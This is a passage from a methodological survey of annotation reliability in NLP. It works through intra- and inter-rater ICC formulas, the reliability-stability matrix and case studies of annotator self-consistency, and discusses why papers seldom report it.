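An organiser who calculates the ICC from one rater's scores alone gets a slightly different answer. Severity adds the same amount to every score that this rater gives, so it creates no variance within their list and drops out of both halves of the fraction:

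intra-rater ICC for one rater = (items + settled views) / (items + settled views + noise) = 0.65 / 0.90 = 0.72

The noise is 0.25 in both calculations, but it is a smaller share of the pooled variance because harsh and lenient raters spread the scores out. If severity had a variance of 0.60 instead of 0.10, the pooled intra-rater ICC would rise to 0.83 although no rater had become more consistent, while the single-rater ICC would stay at 0.72. The inter-rater ICC would fall to 0.33. The single-rater ICC is therefore a better measure of one person's consistency, and an average of single-rater ICCs is easier to interpret than a pooled ICC when severity varies a lot.

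Gwet's 2008 formula for several raters gives a third value, because it averages the raters' scores for each item before calculating the variance between items. With five raters, this cuts the variance from settled views to a fifth, and the ICC is 0.53 / 0.78, or 0.68. "Intra-rater ICC" could therefore mean 0.68, 0.72 or 0.75 for the same data, so a paper should state which formula it used.

AgreeStat's *Intraclass Correlations under the Random Factorial Design*, another chapter from Gwet's handbook, calculates the inter-rater and pooled intra-rater ICCs from one dataset. Four raters measured how fast eight children could breathe out, and measured some of the children more than once. The estimated variances were 1,627 for the children, 83 for the raters and 461 for error. These give an inter-rater ICC of 0.75 and a pooled intra-rater ICC of 0.79. The estimated variance for the raters' settled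 views was negative, which is impossible for a variance, so Gwet set it to zero and attributed the problem to the small amount of data.

An analysis of variance supplies the ingredients. It reports a "mean square" for each source, which measures how much the averages for that source vary. When every rater scores every item in every round, the four variances are:

noise = residual mean square

settled views = (rater-by-item mean square − residual mean square) / rounds

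severity = (rater mean square − rater-by-item mean square) / (items × rounds)

items = (item mean square − rater-by-item mean square) / (raters × rounds)

Suppose five raters score 100 texts twice, and the software outputs mean squares of 5.55 for items, 20.55 for raters, 0.55 for the rater-by-item combination and 0.25 for the residual. The variance from noise is the residual mean square, 0.25. The variance from settled views is (0.55 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.15, from severity (20.55 − 0.55) / 200 = 0.10, and from items (5.55 − 0.55) / 10 = 0.50. These are the variances in the example above.

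A single round of annotation gives only the combined variance of settled views and noise, 0.40. The inter-rater ICC is still 0.50, but the pooled intra-rater ICC could be anything from 0.60, if the whole 0.40 is noise, to 1.00, if it all comes from settled views.

### Choosing a version of the ICC

Whether severity belongs in the inter-rater formula depends on how the project will use the scores. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2022), in *Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, recommend including it when the project will compare scores with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark. Including it gives the ICC for agreement, which is 0.50 in the example. If only the ranking of the items matters and the same raters score all of them, the formula can leave severity out because it shifts every item equally. The result is the ICC for consistency, which is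 0.50 / 0.90, or 0.56.

Crowdsourced projects rarely meet the second condition, because different workers score different items. An item that gets harsh raters drops in the ranking, so the formula has to include some of the severity variance again. If no two items share a rater, it has to include all of that variance, and the two versions are identical.

Researchers must also decide whether to treat the raters as a sample from a larger pool or as the only raters of interest. AgreeStat's *Intraclass Correlations under the Mixed Factorial Design* covers the second case, where the intra-rater ICC remains a valid measure of reproducibility but the inter-rater ICC measures only consistency. Ten Hove and colleagues think researchers should almost never treat their raters as the only ones of interest, because even raters chosen for convenience represent others who could have done the job.

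The usual shorthand for these versions causes confusion. ICC(2,1) normally means agreement between single ratings from a sample of raters, and ICC(3,1) means consistency between fixed raters. Yet the back-muscle researchers chose ICC(3,1) partly because they took it to measure absolute agreement. Ten Hove and colleagues ask researchers to report every variance as well as the ICC, which would let readers calculate the version they need.

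For one rater's two rounds, the simplest version compares the variance between items with the variance within them. With two rounds it is

(item mean square − within-item mean square) / (item mean square + within-item mean square)

Gwet illustrates the calculation with cholesterol readings for ten people, treated as if one laboratory had measured each person twice. The mean squares are 1,323.56 and 18.25, and the ICC is 0.97. The second reading was higher for eight of the ten people, and the average increase across all ten was 3.7 units. This version of the ICC counts such a shift as inconsistency, whereas an ordinary correlation would ignore it. The ICC is the better choice because an annotator who scores everything ten points higher in the second round should not get a perfect score for self-consistency.

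*Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* explains that the same formula also fits a design in which a different set of raters scores each item. In the running example, the formula would give 0.50 for that design instead of 0.72, because raters' severity and settled views would count as error. The software can't distinguish the two designs, so the person who arranges the columns must do it.

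### More raters or more readings

Averaging several ratings reduces error, but the kind of rating determines which error it reduces. If k different raters score each item once, the average reduces all three sources of error:

reliability = items / (items + (severity + settled views + noise) / k)

If one rater scores each item k times, only the noise shrinks:

reliability = items / (items + severity + settled views + noise / k)

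| Ratings per item | Different raters, one reading each | One rater, repeated readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Averaging ratings from five raters gives a reliability of 0.50 / 0.60, or 0.83, while averaging five readings by one rater gives 0.50 / 0.80, or 0.63. No number of repeat readings by one rater can raise this above 0.67, because that rater's severity and opinions affect every reading. For the same number of ratings, a mixture of raters and repeat readings falls in between. Ten ratings per item give 0.87 if five raters each read everything twice, compared with 0.91 if ten raters each read everything once.

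Adding new raters therefore improves labels more than having the same raters repeat their ratings. Repeats would be equally good only if raters did not differ in severity or opinion, and better only if the new raters were worse than the old ones. But only repeats can show how much of the error is noise, so a sensible budget goes mostly to additional raters, with enough repeats on a sample of items to estimate the noise.

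Repeated readings by the same rater are more useful if the project wants each person's own judgement, as in Gaudeau's proposal to train essay-scoring programs on individual markers. Severity and settled views are then part of what the project measures, and noise is the only error. Another rater's scores would add nothing to the record of one rater's opinion, but five readings by that rater would raise its reliability from 0.75 for a single reading to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 / 5), or 0.94.

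Each additional repeat also adds less to a measurement of noise. Gwet simulated 10,000 confidence intervals for each of many designs, holding the total number of readings fixed and varying the number per item. When the true intra-rater ICC was above 0.5, two to four readings per item gave the narrowest intervals. For lower values, Gwet recommends four or five. A rater with time for 100 readings is generally better off reading 50 texts twice, or perhaps 25 texts four times, than ten texts ten times. Gwet also found that estimates are not very precise when the true ICC is below 0.80, as it likely is for most subjective annotation.

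### Intervals of uncertainty

Free guides and software cover most of these calculations. Hallgren's *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data* (2012) gives commands for kappa and the ICC in the statistics programs SPSS and R. Gwet's *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability* is probably the most complete published guide to confidence intervals for these coefficients. The publisher offers free chapters from the volume on numerical ratings, including formulas for intervals and sample sizes. The chapter with the breathing measurements covers both kinds of reliability for the design in which every rater scores every item, which most repeat rounds use.

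Ten Hove and colleagues provide R code for inter-rater ICCs that also handles incomplete designs, because it uses the packages lme4 and brms to estimate variances directly. An analyst with repeat data can use the same packages to fit separate effects for the item, the rater and the combination of the two, so that the remaining variance is noise. The brms package produces thousands of plausible values for each variance. Calculating both ICCs from every set of values gives an interval for each ICC and for the difference between them. Ten Hove and colleagues advise having at least three raters for an accurate inter-rater ICC, and the same caution applies to any estimate of severity.

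The programs that Hayes and Krippendorff published in 2007 calculate intervals for alpha by bootstrapping, which works for every coefficient in this section. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* gives an example to follow. Three evaluators scored 132 chatbot answers to dental questions, and the researchers drew 5,000 samples of answers, always keeping an answer's three scores together. If there is a repeat round, the analyst should keep together all of an item's ratings, from every rater and both rounds.

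That rule matters most for the corrected kappa. Its numerator and denominator come from the same items, so combining a separate interval for each would give an interval of the wrong width. The analyst should recalculate the whole ratio in each bootstrap sample.

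## Interpreting the two results together

Two projects can have the same low agreement between annotators for opposite reasons, and one may need clearer guidelines while the other should leave its labels alone. Abercrombie and colleagues designed the reliability-stability matrix to separate such cases. It is a grid with agreement between annotators on one axis and annotators' agreement with themselves on the other, for either a whole dataset or a single item. They circulated the first version in 2023 and published it under this name in 2025.

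| | Annotators disagree with each other | Annotators agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators repeat their own labels | Subjective: people hold different, steady views | Straightforward item, good guidelines |
| Annotators change their own labels | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor annotation | Systematic errors, or a change of values between rounds |

The top row assumes that opinions last. Someone who finds a remark offensive should still find it offensive two weeks later, so annotators who repeat their own labels but differ from one another probably see the matter differently. If a text is unclear, annotators contradict themselves as well as each other. Careless annotators do the same, so the cell where both kinds of agreement are low has two very different interpretations.

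Abercrombie and colleagues expected that annotators would rarely agree with each other but not with themselves. Such agreement would have to come from luck or from crowdworkers clicking through the task at random. They made an exception for events such as #MeToo, which could change a whole population's standards between the two rounds of annotation.

### Testing the matrix

They tried the matrix on four published English datasets. Two involve social judgements about whether a comment is offensive and whether a text is positive, negative or objective. The other two are linguistic. In the entailment task, annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the anaphora task, they decide whether a phrase refers to anything (the "it" in "it is raining" does not). The researchers took 50 items from each dataset, all with high disagreement among the original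 annotators. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled all 200 items twice, two weeks apart.

| Task | Agreement between annotators | Agreement with self | Ambiguous | Subjective | Straightforward | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 30% | 18% | 38% | 14% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 46% | 10% | 38% | 6% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 48% | 20% | 28% | 4% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 22% | 10% | 56% | 12% |
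| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 36.5% | 14.5% | 40% | 9% |

The last four columns give the share of items in each cell of the matrix. Two labels for the same item differed 33.3% of the time when they came from two people and 25.8% of the time when they came from the same person, which is a surprisingly small difference. All 16 workers agreed with themselves between 67.5% and 81.5% of the time, so the inconsistency did not come from a single careless worker.

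Cohen's kappa averaged 0.04 between annotators and 0.23 for annotators with themselves. The very low value between annotators may come mostly from the method. The researchers describe these kappas as averages across items, and if they estimated chance separately for each item, a value near zero between annotators is almost automatic. Suppose 12 of 16 people call a comment offensive. Two picked at random agree 60% of the time, while chance agreement from the same 12-to-4 split is 62.5%, so kappa falls just below zero however sensible the labels are. The 0.23 would then mean that people who dissent on an item have only a weak tendency to dissent on it again. The raw percentages fit this explanation, because 1 − 25.8 / 33.3 is also 0.23.

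The researchers predicted that the social tasks would be more subjective than the linguistic ones, with higher self-agreement, but they were not. Entailment had the largest share of items in the subjective cell, and sentiment tied with anaphora for the smallest.

The experiment also did not validate the matrix. Abercrombie and colleagues had two postdoctoral researchers label each item subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, to check whether these labels matched the matrix's cells. The two often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offensive language, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. Even after they resolved their disagreements with a third researcher, the labels did not explain the annotators' agreement scores (p = 0.26).

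That result doesn't refute the matrix either. The descriptions were so unreliable that the test would probably have failed even if the four readings were right. Each item's position was also uncertain. With 16 people per item, a self-agreement of 74% has a margin of error of about 21 points either way, and many items near a dividing line would land in a different cell with another 16 people.

Workers changed about one answer in four, but this rate probably overstates the inconsistency in an ordinary dataset because the items were all disputed. If a fifth of a dataset were as contentious as these items and annotators repeated 95% of their labels on the rest, they would repeat about 91% overall. Still, the experiment shows that self-agreement on hard items can be far below the 100% that researchers implicitly assume when they don't measure it.

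The matrix also has a logical flaw that better data would not fix. An annotator may notice only one reading of an ambiguous text and return to it every time, which makes the text look subjective when it is ambiguous. Chew and colleagues found a hint of this in the sentence-pair data described in the first section, where annotators later reviewed their own labels and reasons. The odds that annotators rejected their own earlier label were about a third lower on ambiguous pairs than on clear ones. This suggests that the ambiguous pairs did not confuse individual annotators, even though the group disagreed about them.

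### When a changed label is not noise

In the matrix, low self-agreement is a sign of a bad item or bad work, but it can also mean that an annotator has learned something. In the study of social influence by Markiewicz and colleagues, annotators kept an average of 65% of their technique labels when they relabelled the same dialogues. Practice could have improved their labels only by changing some of them.

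When annotators changed a label, they tended to move from a broad, intuitive one to a narrower one with a visible behavioural cue. They kept "Door-in-the-face", in which a large request precedes a smaller one, 75% of the time, but "Liking" only 41% of the time. The psychologists and communication experts also listed more possible consequences per dialogue, averaging 2.28 in the first round and 3.27 in the second, while the adolescents, parents and teachers went only from 2.45 to 2.51. In interviews, annotators said they had reinterpreted irony as manipulation and noticed hidden intent in remarks they had first taken as neutral.

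Not all of the changes were improvements, though. The non-experts changed their labels more often than the experts but showed fewer signs of learning. Some annotators noticed changes that they couldn't fully explain. The small gain from training a language model on the later labels disappeared when the researchers required only two of the five annotators to agree on a label instead of three. The low self-agreement seems to reflect both learning and ordinary noise, in proportions that nobody measured.

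In the Estonian dataset of Gailit and colleagues, the two returning annotators' new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own earlier scores (0.58 and 0.42). Under the limit that applies to noisy essay markers, the correlation between the two annotators should not exceed √(0.58 × 0.42), or 0.49, if their errors are unrelated and their standards stay the same. The observed correlation is higher, so their errors must have been related, their standards must have changed, or both.

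Part of the explanation is that the disputed texts contained more than their share of first-round slips. But scores from a fourth annotator, whom the researchers hired later, suggest that slips alone don't explain the result. On the full set of 1,000 texts, this annotator agreed with the original three at least as well as they agreed with one another. On the 250 disputed texts, the fourth annotator's scores correlated at only 0.42 and 0.40 with the two returning annotators' new scores. These correlations should have been close to 0.68 if the disappearance of slips were the only cause.

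The two returning annotators therefore seem to have developed a shared standard that the new, fourth annotator did not have. Both had scored all 1,000 texts before, and both saw the disputed texts in a single batch, whereas the fourth annotator saw them mixed with ordinary ones. Either experience could have moved their standards in the same direction, but the data can't show which, or whether the new standard was better. The third original annotator, who had given 625 of the 1,000 texts a score of exactly 0 or 100, did not return. These extreme scores probably caused many of the disputes, but no repeat round tested whether the annotator would give them again.

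Inconsistency can also have a structure that kappa does not capture. Shvets examined how the expert's labels for three Sumerian myths changed across three readings. In *Inanna's Descent*, the expert started the same narrative function at the same place in two readings about as often as chance would predict (8 times, against 6.3). But the two starts were one step apart 30 times, against 12 expected by chance. The expert saw much the same sequence of events each time but was unsure where one phase ended and the next began. Kappa counts each of those displaced passages as a mismatch. Shvets designed the test after noticing the pattern, and there was only one reader, so it needs repeating with others.

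The most direct way to find out whether a label was a mistake is to ask the person who gave it. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI*, which created the sentence-pair data that Chew and colleagues reanalysed. When the annotators reviewed the labels and the reasons given for them, they upheld 1,712 of their own 1,933 labels (88.6%). Krippendorff's alpha between annotators was 0.35 for the original labels and 0.50 after the researchers removed the labels rejected by the annotators who gave them.

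The annotators therefore attributed some of that disagreement to their own errors, but much of it remained. The method is time-consuming, taking each annotator about 26 hours for labelling and another 15 for judging. It also cannot replace a blind repeat round, because each person saw everyone else's reasons before judging their own, and a colleague's good argument may have changed some minds.

### What to do about each pattern

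The matrix has no standard cutoffs for "high" and "low", and a rare label can lower kappa even when annotators are careful. Comparing the two results with their intervals is therefore safer than using a single threshold to assign a dataset to a cell. Self-agreement should be considered first because it limits how much annotators can agree with each other.

If both are low, the organiser should break self-agreement down by annotator and by label. The remedy depends on where the changes gather:

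- If most of them come from one or two people, retrain those people and give them a new set of repeats. Drop anyone who is still inconsistent, and have someone else relabel their items.
- If everyone wavers on the same labels, revise the guidelines. Show the annotators the items they changed, ask which answer they now stand by and why, and add the hard cases as examples. One of Gailit and colleagues' annotators wondered whether "all humans have a right to clean drinking water" is an objective statement, which is a question that guidelines can settle.
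- If everyone wavers on the same items even with better guidelines, the texts probably lack the information needed. Supply more context, offer a "can't tell" option, or collect more labels per item and keep their distribution.

Retraining does not fix every kind of error. *Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) followed a project on persuasion techniques in memes, in which an expert rechecked about 100 memes a week and discussed the errors with the annotators. Errors fell after the first few weeks. Wrong labels for a particular technique tended to peak, then drop quickly after the expert explained it. Missed techniques were more common (1,102 cases, against 706 wrong labels) and persisted through the project. A definition helps an annotator who has confused two techniques more than one who noticed neither. Chew and colleagues list shorter sessions, breaks, a random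 order of items and a check on response times as remedies for lapses of attention.

If annotators are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other, having the same people label the items again will only reproduce the disagreement. The remedy depends on whether the task has a right answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates tasks by whether annotators must rely on personal beliefs and experience. A question about vitamin D has a right answer, so the organiser should have an expert check a sample, correct whoever is wrong and calibrate the group. For a question about what is insulting, the organiser should keep each annotator's labels instead of taking a majority vote, and spend any remaining money on more and different people.

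*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* seems to show stable disagreement between annotators. They usually gave the same rating the second time, but alpha between them was 0.61 for form, 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for meaning. Two annotators' ratings were within one point of each other about 80% of the time. There were few repeat ratings, so the evidence that each person's idea of "similar in meaning" is stable is thin. A larger repeat round would be worth running before treating the differences as viewpoints. Even firm evidence of stability would not make the differences legitimate. Chew and colleagues point out that annotators can consistently agree with each other because they share a crude shortcut or attended the same training.

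If annotators agree with each other more than with themselves, something probably changed between rounds. The organiser should compare the guideline versions, dates and item order, and check whether most label changes went in the same direction. The organiser should not average the two rounds together, since they may reflect different standards. A new annotator who labels a sample without having seen the first round, as the fourth Estonian annotator did, can show whether outsiders share the new standard.

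If agreement is high on both measures, the project can go ahead, but its labels still need to be checked against an expert's. In Bassi and colleagues' project, agreement between annotators in a given week had little relation to how well they matched the expert, though a real link could have gone undetected with only 13 weeks of data. Labels that two annotators agreed on in discussion with a moderator matched the expert much better, with kappas of 0.46 to 0.61, compared with 0.13 to 0.38 for single annotators.

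### When a study reports only agreement between annotators

As with essay markers, high agreement between annotators guarantees some self-consistency if their errors are unrelated. Low agreement could come from consistent differences between annotators or from noise in each annotator's labels, and the correction for attenuation can't separate the two without each annotator's intra-rater reliability.

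When agreement is low, the pattern of disagreements can still show where the problem is. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two native speakers sorted 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety into categories, with a kappa of 0.38. In 244 of their 489 disagreements, one annotator chose a leftover category and the other chose one of three specific categories. Among the 513 posts that neither annotator put in the leftover category, kappa was 0.51. The boundary of that category clearly needs work. One annotator also used the label for social and political anxiety 229 times, while the other used it only 120 times. Random slips by equally careful annotators would be unlikely to produce such a large difference, so the two probably understood the label differently.

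Comparing pairs of annotators can show who disagrees with the others, but not why. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement on whether a text was stigmatising fell to 39% in the round when a new annotator joined, and the newcomer's AC1 with the two returning annotators was only 0.08 and 0.11. The newcomer might have been careless, undertrained or consistently applying a different idea of stigma. The researchers discussed the disagreements and revised the guidelines, which was sensible whatever the cause. But only a repeat round, with the newcomer labelling the same texts again, could have distinguished a careless annotator, whom a project might drop, from one with a consistent but different view, whom it might want to keep.

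Blocs of annotators who agree with each other are better evidence of steady differences. Suppose Annotators A and B agree on 85% of items, C and D also agree on 85%, and anyone from one pair agrees with anyone from the other on only 60%. Random slips would lower all of a person's agreement figures and could not split four people into two blocs, so each bloc must have a fairly consistent standard of its own. This inference needs at least four annotators who have labelled many of the same items, and separate agreement figures for each pair. The average across all six pairs, 68% here, would hide the blocs.

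## Why NLP papers usually report only agreement between annotators

In September 2022, Abercrombie and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, for papers that report intra-annotator agreement. They found 138, then removed duplicates, papers that collected no repeat labels, and papers that used "intra-" for something else, such as agreement between different items. That left 56 of more than 80,000 papers, or under 0.07%.

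This percentage makes the practice look rarer than it is, because most of the 80,000 papers involve no annotation. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 3,000 papers published in the field's main venues between 2018 and 2025 and found human annotation in 1,085 (36%). If the same share held across the whole Anthology, about 29,000 papers would contain annotation, and 56 would be roughly one in 500 of those.

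The search also missed some papers. In the same article, Abercrombie and colleagues cite *An annotation scheme for discourse-level argumentation in research articles* (Teufel, Carletta and Moens, 1999), which reports both kinds of agreement but is not among the 56. The search may have missed it because it uses the content-analysis term "stability". But even if the search found only one in ten of the relevant papers, the true share would still be about 2%.

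### How many papers report agreement between annotators

Reporting agreement between annotators is much more common, though far from universal. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a survey of text-generation research by Celikyilmaz and colleagues, in which 18% of 135 papers reported it. *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023), a review of how people evaluate NLP systems, found it in 58 of 173 papers (34%). *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found it in 46% of 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long texts written by models. The three samples cover different kinds of paper, so the apparent rise may not be real.

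Mei and colleagues gave credit for any figure for agreement between annotators, however little the paper explained it, but only 51% of papers with more than one annotator reported one. Their 20-item checklist includes agreement between annotators and the number of items used to calculate it, but not annotators' agreement with themselves. Kunilovskaya and colleagues sorted 2,667 annotation tasks using 26 categories, none of which covers annotators' agreement with themselves, so neither audit updates the 2022 count.

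### The exceptions

The table in Abercrombie and colleagues' paper lists 29 of its 56 papers under machine translation, including one study of language documentation that they elsewhere count as syntax. Of the 29, 13 are overview papers from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where people judge the output of competing translation systems. The organisers had judges rate some items again and published how often the judges agreed with their own earlier ratings.

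The list includes the WMT overview papers for every year from 2007 to 2018 and for 2021. Philipp Koehn and Christof Monz co-wrote all 13. Most likely, a small group of organisers began to measure self-agreement and later papers kept the practice. The 2019 and 2020 papers are missing, either because they reported no self-agreement figure or because the search did not find them.

The other papers cover varied topics, including part-of-speech tagging for Scots, children's reading aloud, and word similarity in Swedish. Only one is on abusive language, where one might most expect opinions to change, and three of the survey's five authors co-wrote it.

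Of these 56 papers, 15 gave too little information to work out the interval between the first and second label. In most of the others, annotators relabelled the items in the same session, which inflates self-agreement. The longer intervals ranged from a few minutes to a year. Where authors gave a reason for the repeats, it was usually quality control, and none suggested that an annotator's inconsistency might be informative in itself.

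*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (October 2026), a study of the growing use of antithesis in NLP papers, did use repeats to interpret disagreement. Two annotators judged whether particular uses were annoying, with some repeats hidden among the items. They gave the same one of three labels about 70% of the time but rarely found the same uses annoying, scoring about 0.25 on a measure where 1 means marking exactly the same uses as annoying. Each was much more consistent with their own earlier "annoying" labels than with the other's, so the researchers concluded that the disagreement came more from different tastes than from inconsistency. They could not have concluded this without repeats, though repeats seen soon after the originals would exaggerate the contrast.

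### Reasons on record

The best-documented reason is the convention that Carletta's 1996 proposal brought in from content analysis, where stability, or intra-rater agreement, counts as the weakest test of reliability. Artstein describes the procedure that followed, in which several annotators label a sample and the researchers revise the guidelines until agreement is high enough for one annotator to label the rest.

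In this procedure, the agreement study tests the guidelines, so a separate test of one person's consistency seems redundant. But the convention did not rule out measuring both. Carletta was second author on the 1999 paper that measured both, three years after the proposal that shaped the field's practice. Later researchers kept only the measure of agreement between annotators.

Artstein's other reason for using different annotators is memory, which is mainly a reason not to repeat items immediately. The researchers who collected repeats seem to have worried about memory less than Artstein did, since most repeated items within a session.

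Guides and checklists also leave out intra-annotator agreement. James compares 14 agreement measures in a guide published in March 2026 and presents all of them as ways to compare annotators with one another. The bibliography includes *Consistency is Key*, in which Abercrombie and colleagues call for intra-annotator agreement, but James cites it as an example of work with numerical scores. Mei and colleagues offer a model paragraph for authors to copy, which covers the number of annotators, their background, their training and their agreement with each other. This advice gives authors no reason to have annotators label the same items again.

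It is less clear that papers leave out intra-rater agreement because the guides do. In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced its Responsible NLP Checklist, which asks authors to reflect on their data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether it changed what authors report. They scored each annotation task by the share of applicable details reported, such as who the annotators were and how many labelled each item. The scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, took a small step up in 2022 and then rose more slowly than before. Since the checklist had so little effect on the details it covers, its omission of intra-rater agreement probably doesn't explain why papers leave it out. The guides and the papers more likely reflect the same habit.

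### Reasons that have to be inferred

Abercrombie and colleagues think that researchers assume annotators agree with themselves 100% of the time, "by omitting to consider it". This is an interpretation, because readers can't tell from the omission alone whether researchers never thought about self-agreement or considered it and decided it was unimportant.

The two 2026 audits offer some support for the first possibility. Both teams were studying poor annotation practice, and both checked their own annotators by comparing them with other people. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had at least two people code each paper in their reference set, and these people agreed on 79.2% of the entries (Krippendorff's alpha 0.585). Agreement was only 52% on some categories, such as the annotators' level of expertise, which the team plausibly attributes to vague descriptions in the papers. Having the same people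 code the papers again could have tested this explanation, because a vague description should make people contradict themselves as well as each other. If even specialists in annotation do not think of this test, most NLP researchers probably don't either.

Some researchers may collect repeats without reporting the results. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to read the papers, and their instructions to it listed "gold or repeat questions" alongside attention checks as ways to find and remove bad annotators. Among papers that used crowdworkers, 72% of those on social topics and 62.5% of the rest described some filtering of this kind. Nobody has counted how many of them used repeats. A project that drops workers who contradict themselves has measured self-agreement, but it publishes only the cleaned data, which look more consistent than the workers were.

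Researchers can also use a second round to measure agreement between annotators again. In the SummEval benchmark, experts scored model-written news summaries in two rounds, and Haldar and Hockenmaier report that kappa between the experts rose from 0.41 after the first round to 0.71 after the second.

Researchers in other fields give cost as the reason, and it must matter in NLP too, though the sums are often small. In the audit by Mei and colleagues, the median paper had three annotators and 170 items, which makes 510 ratings if every annotator rated every item. Having each annotator repeat 50 items, the minimum for measuring each person's consistency, would add 150 ratings, or 29%. For a dataset of 10,000 items with three labels each, the same 150 ratings would add 0.5%. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimated that coding and adjudicating their 41 reference papers cost about €6,300 in staff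 time. Repeating a fifth of that work would have cost at most €1,260, compared with the €8,300 they spent on having a language model read the remaining papers.

Money is also a poor explanation for leaving out agreement between annotators, which costs nothing to calculate once the labels exist. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) reviewed machine learning papers in social computing, including 37 in which several people labelled the same items. Of those 37, 30% did not report agreement. In a field where many authors skip this free calculation, few will run a second round of annotation, whatever it costs.

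The delay may be a bigger obstacle than the money. A two-week gap is awkward for a team that collects its ratings shortly before a conference deadline. That would fit Kunilovskaya and colleagues' finding that authors describe annotation in less detail when people judge a model's output than when they build a dataset, but the link with deadlines is a guess.

Crowdworkers are hard to bring back, as the drop-out from earlier repeat rounds shows, but this reason applies less often now. Their share of the annotation tasks in Kunilovskaya and colleagues' data fell from 46.7% before 2022 to 25.0% afterwards. Of the papers in Mei and colleagues' audit that describe their annotators, half used domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used the papers' authors. A research team can usually reach its own students again two weeks later, and can certainly reach its authors.

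Researchers can seldom calculate annotators' self-agreement from published datasets. Abercrombie and colleagues could use only datasets that listed each annotator's labels separately, and many projects release one combined label per item. Separate labels let others calculate agreement between annotators later, but self-agreement can't be calculated unless annotators labeled some items more than once. Haldar and Hockenmaier found self-reliability data "completely missing" from the human annotations in existing benchmarks, and datasets of people's preferences between model outputs usually lack repeated labels too. The lack of data is mainly a result of the habit of reporting only agreement between annotators, but it also helps preserve that habit. Without published figures, researchers don't know what level of self-agreement is normal, and reviewers have no reason to ask about it.

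### Whether agreement between annotators is enough

The strongest defence of reporting only agreement between annotators is that measuring intra-rater reliability as well is unnecessary. Disagreement between annotators already includes each person's noise, so annotators who agree well with each other must also be individually consistent. If they agree less well, a majority vote will average the noise out.

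The first part of this argument holds when agreement is high. According to Artstein, computational linguists have settled on a coefficient of 0.8 as the threshold for reliable annotation. The limit worked out for essay markers implies that two annotators who agree at 0.8 each have an intra-rater reliability of at least about 0.64, if their errors are unrelated. At 0.4 the minimum falls to 0.16, so the annotators could still be very inconsistent with themselves. Much subjective annotation has agreement closer to 0.4 than to 0.8.

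Majority voting also works well on items where the annotators share a view. Suppose there are two labels and every annotator would settle on the same one, but each sometimes picks the other by mistake. The table shows how often the majority label differs from the one they would all have settled on.

| Each annotator repeats | One annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
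| 90% of their labels | 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 75% | 14.6% | 5.8% | 2.5% |

Three annotators who each repeat only 80% of their labels still produce a majority label that is right more than 96% of the time. For a large dataset with one pooled label per item, that accuracy may be all the organiser needs.

The majority vote is much less reliable when the annotators are divided. Suppose two of the three would settle on "offensive" and the other on "not offensive", and each slips 11.3% of the time as before. The recorded majority is now wrong 19% of the time, because a slip by either of the first two usually reverses it. The majority label on such an item is less stable than any one annotator's own label, and it would change 31% of the time if the same three people voted again.

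The hate speech study by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran shows this with a much larger panel of 22 annotators, whose self-agreement implies a slip rate of about 15%. If all 22 had shared a settled view of each comment, the majority label would almost never have changed between rounds. It changed for 11.6% of the comments, presumably those on which the panel was nearly evenly split. Averaging therefore removes noise where annotators mostly agree, but leaves much of it on the contested items that researchers in this area care about most.

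Researchers who publish only pooled labels can measure the reliability of those pooled labels directly. James describes a framework by Wong and Paritosh, called k-rater reliability, which gives the expected agreement between combined labels instead of individual ones. This is the right figure for judging whether another panel of the same size would produce the same dataset, and it does not require any annotator to label the same item twice.

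This defence does not work for many papers, though, because they do not report any pooling. Only about 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read explain how the researchers handled disagreements, and 38% of those, or about one paper in nine overall, used a majority vote. Other studies may have averaged the scores for each system without describing this as a way to resolve disagreement.

### Where the defence fails

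Agreement between annotators is least helpful when it is low and the organiser needs to know why. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Their kappa over the whole project was 0.76, which is "excellent" on the usual scale for that version of kappa, but it was 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets and 0.60 in the seventh.

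The researchers looked for causes in the time stamps. The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three labels were. Annotation speed and tweet length had no link with agreement.

| Time between the first and last label for a tweet | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

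Two of the students also began giving the same label many times in a row in the later batches, which the researchers took as a sign that the students were labelling without much thought. End-of-term work had spread the students' sessions over more days. The researchers attributed the decline to tiredness and scheduling, and expected much higher agreement on the same tweets under better conditions.

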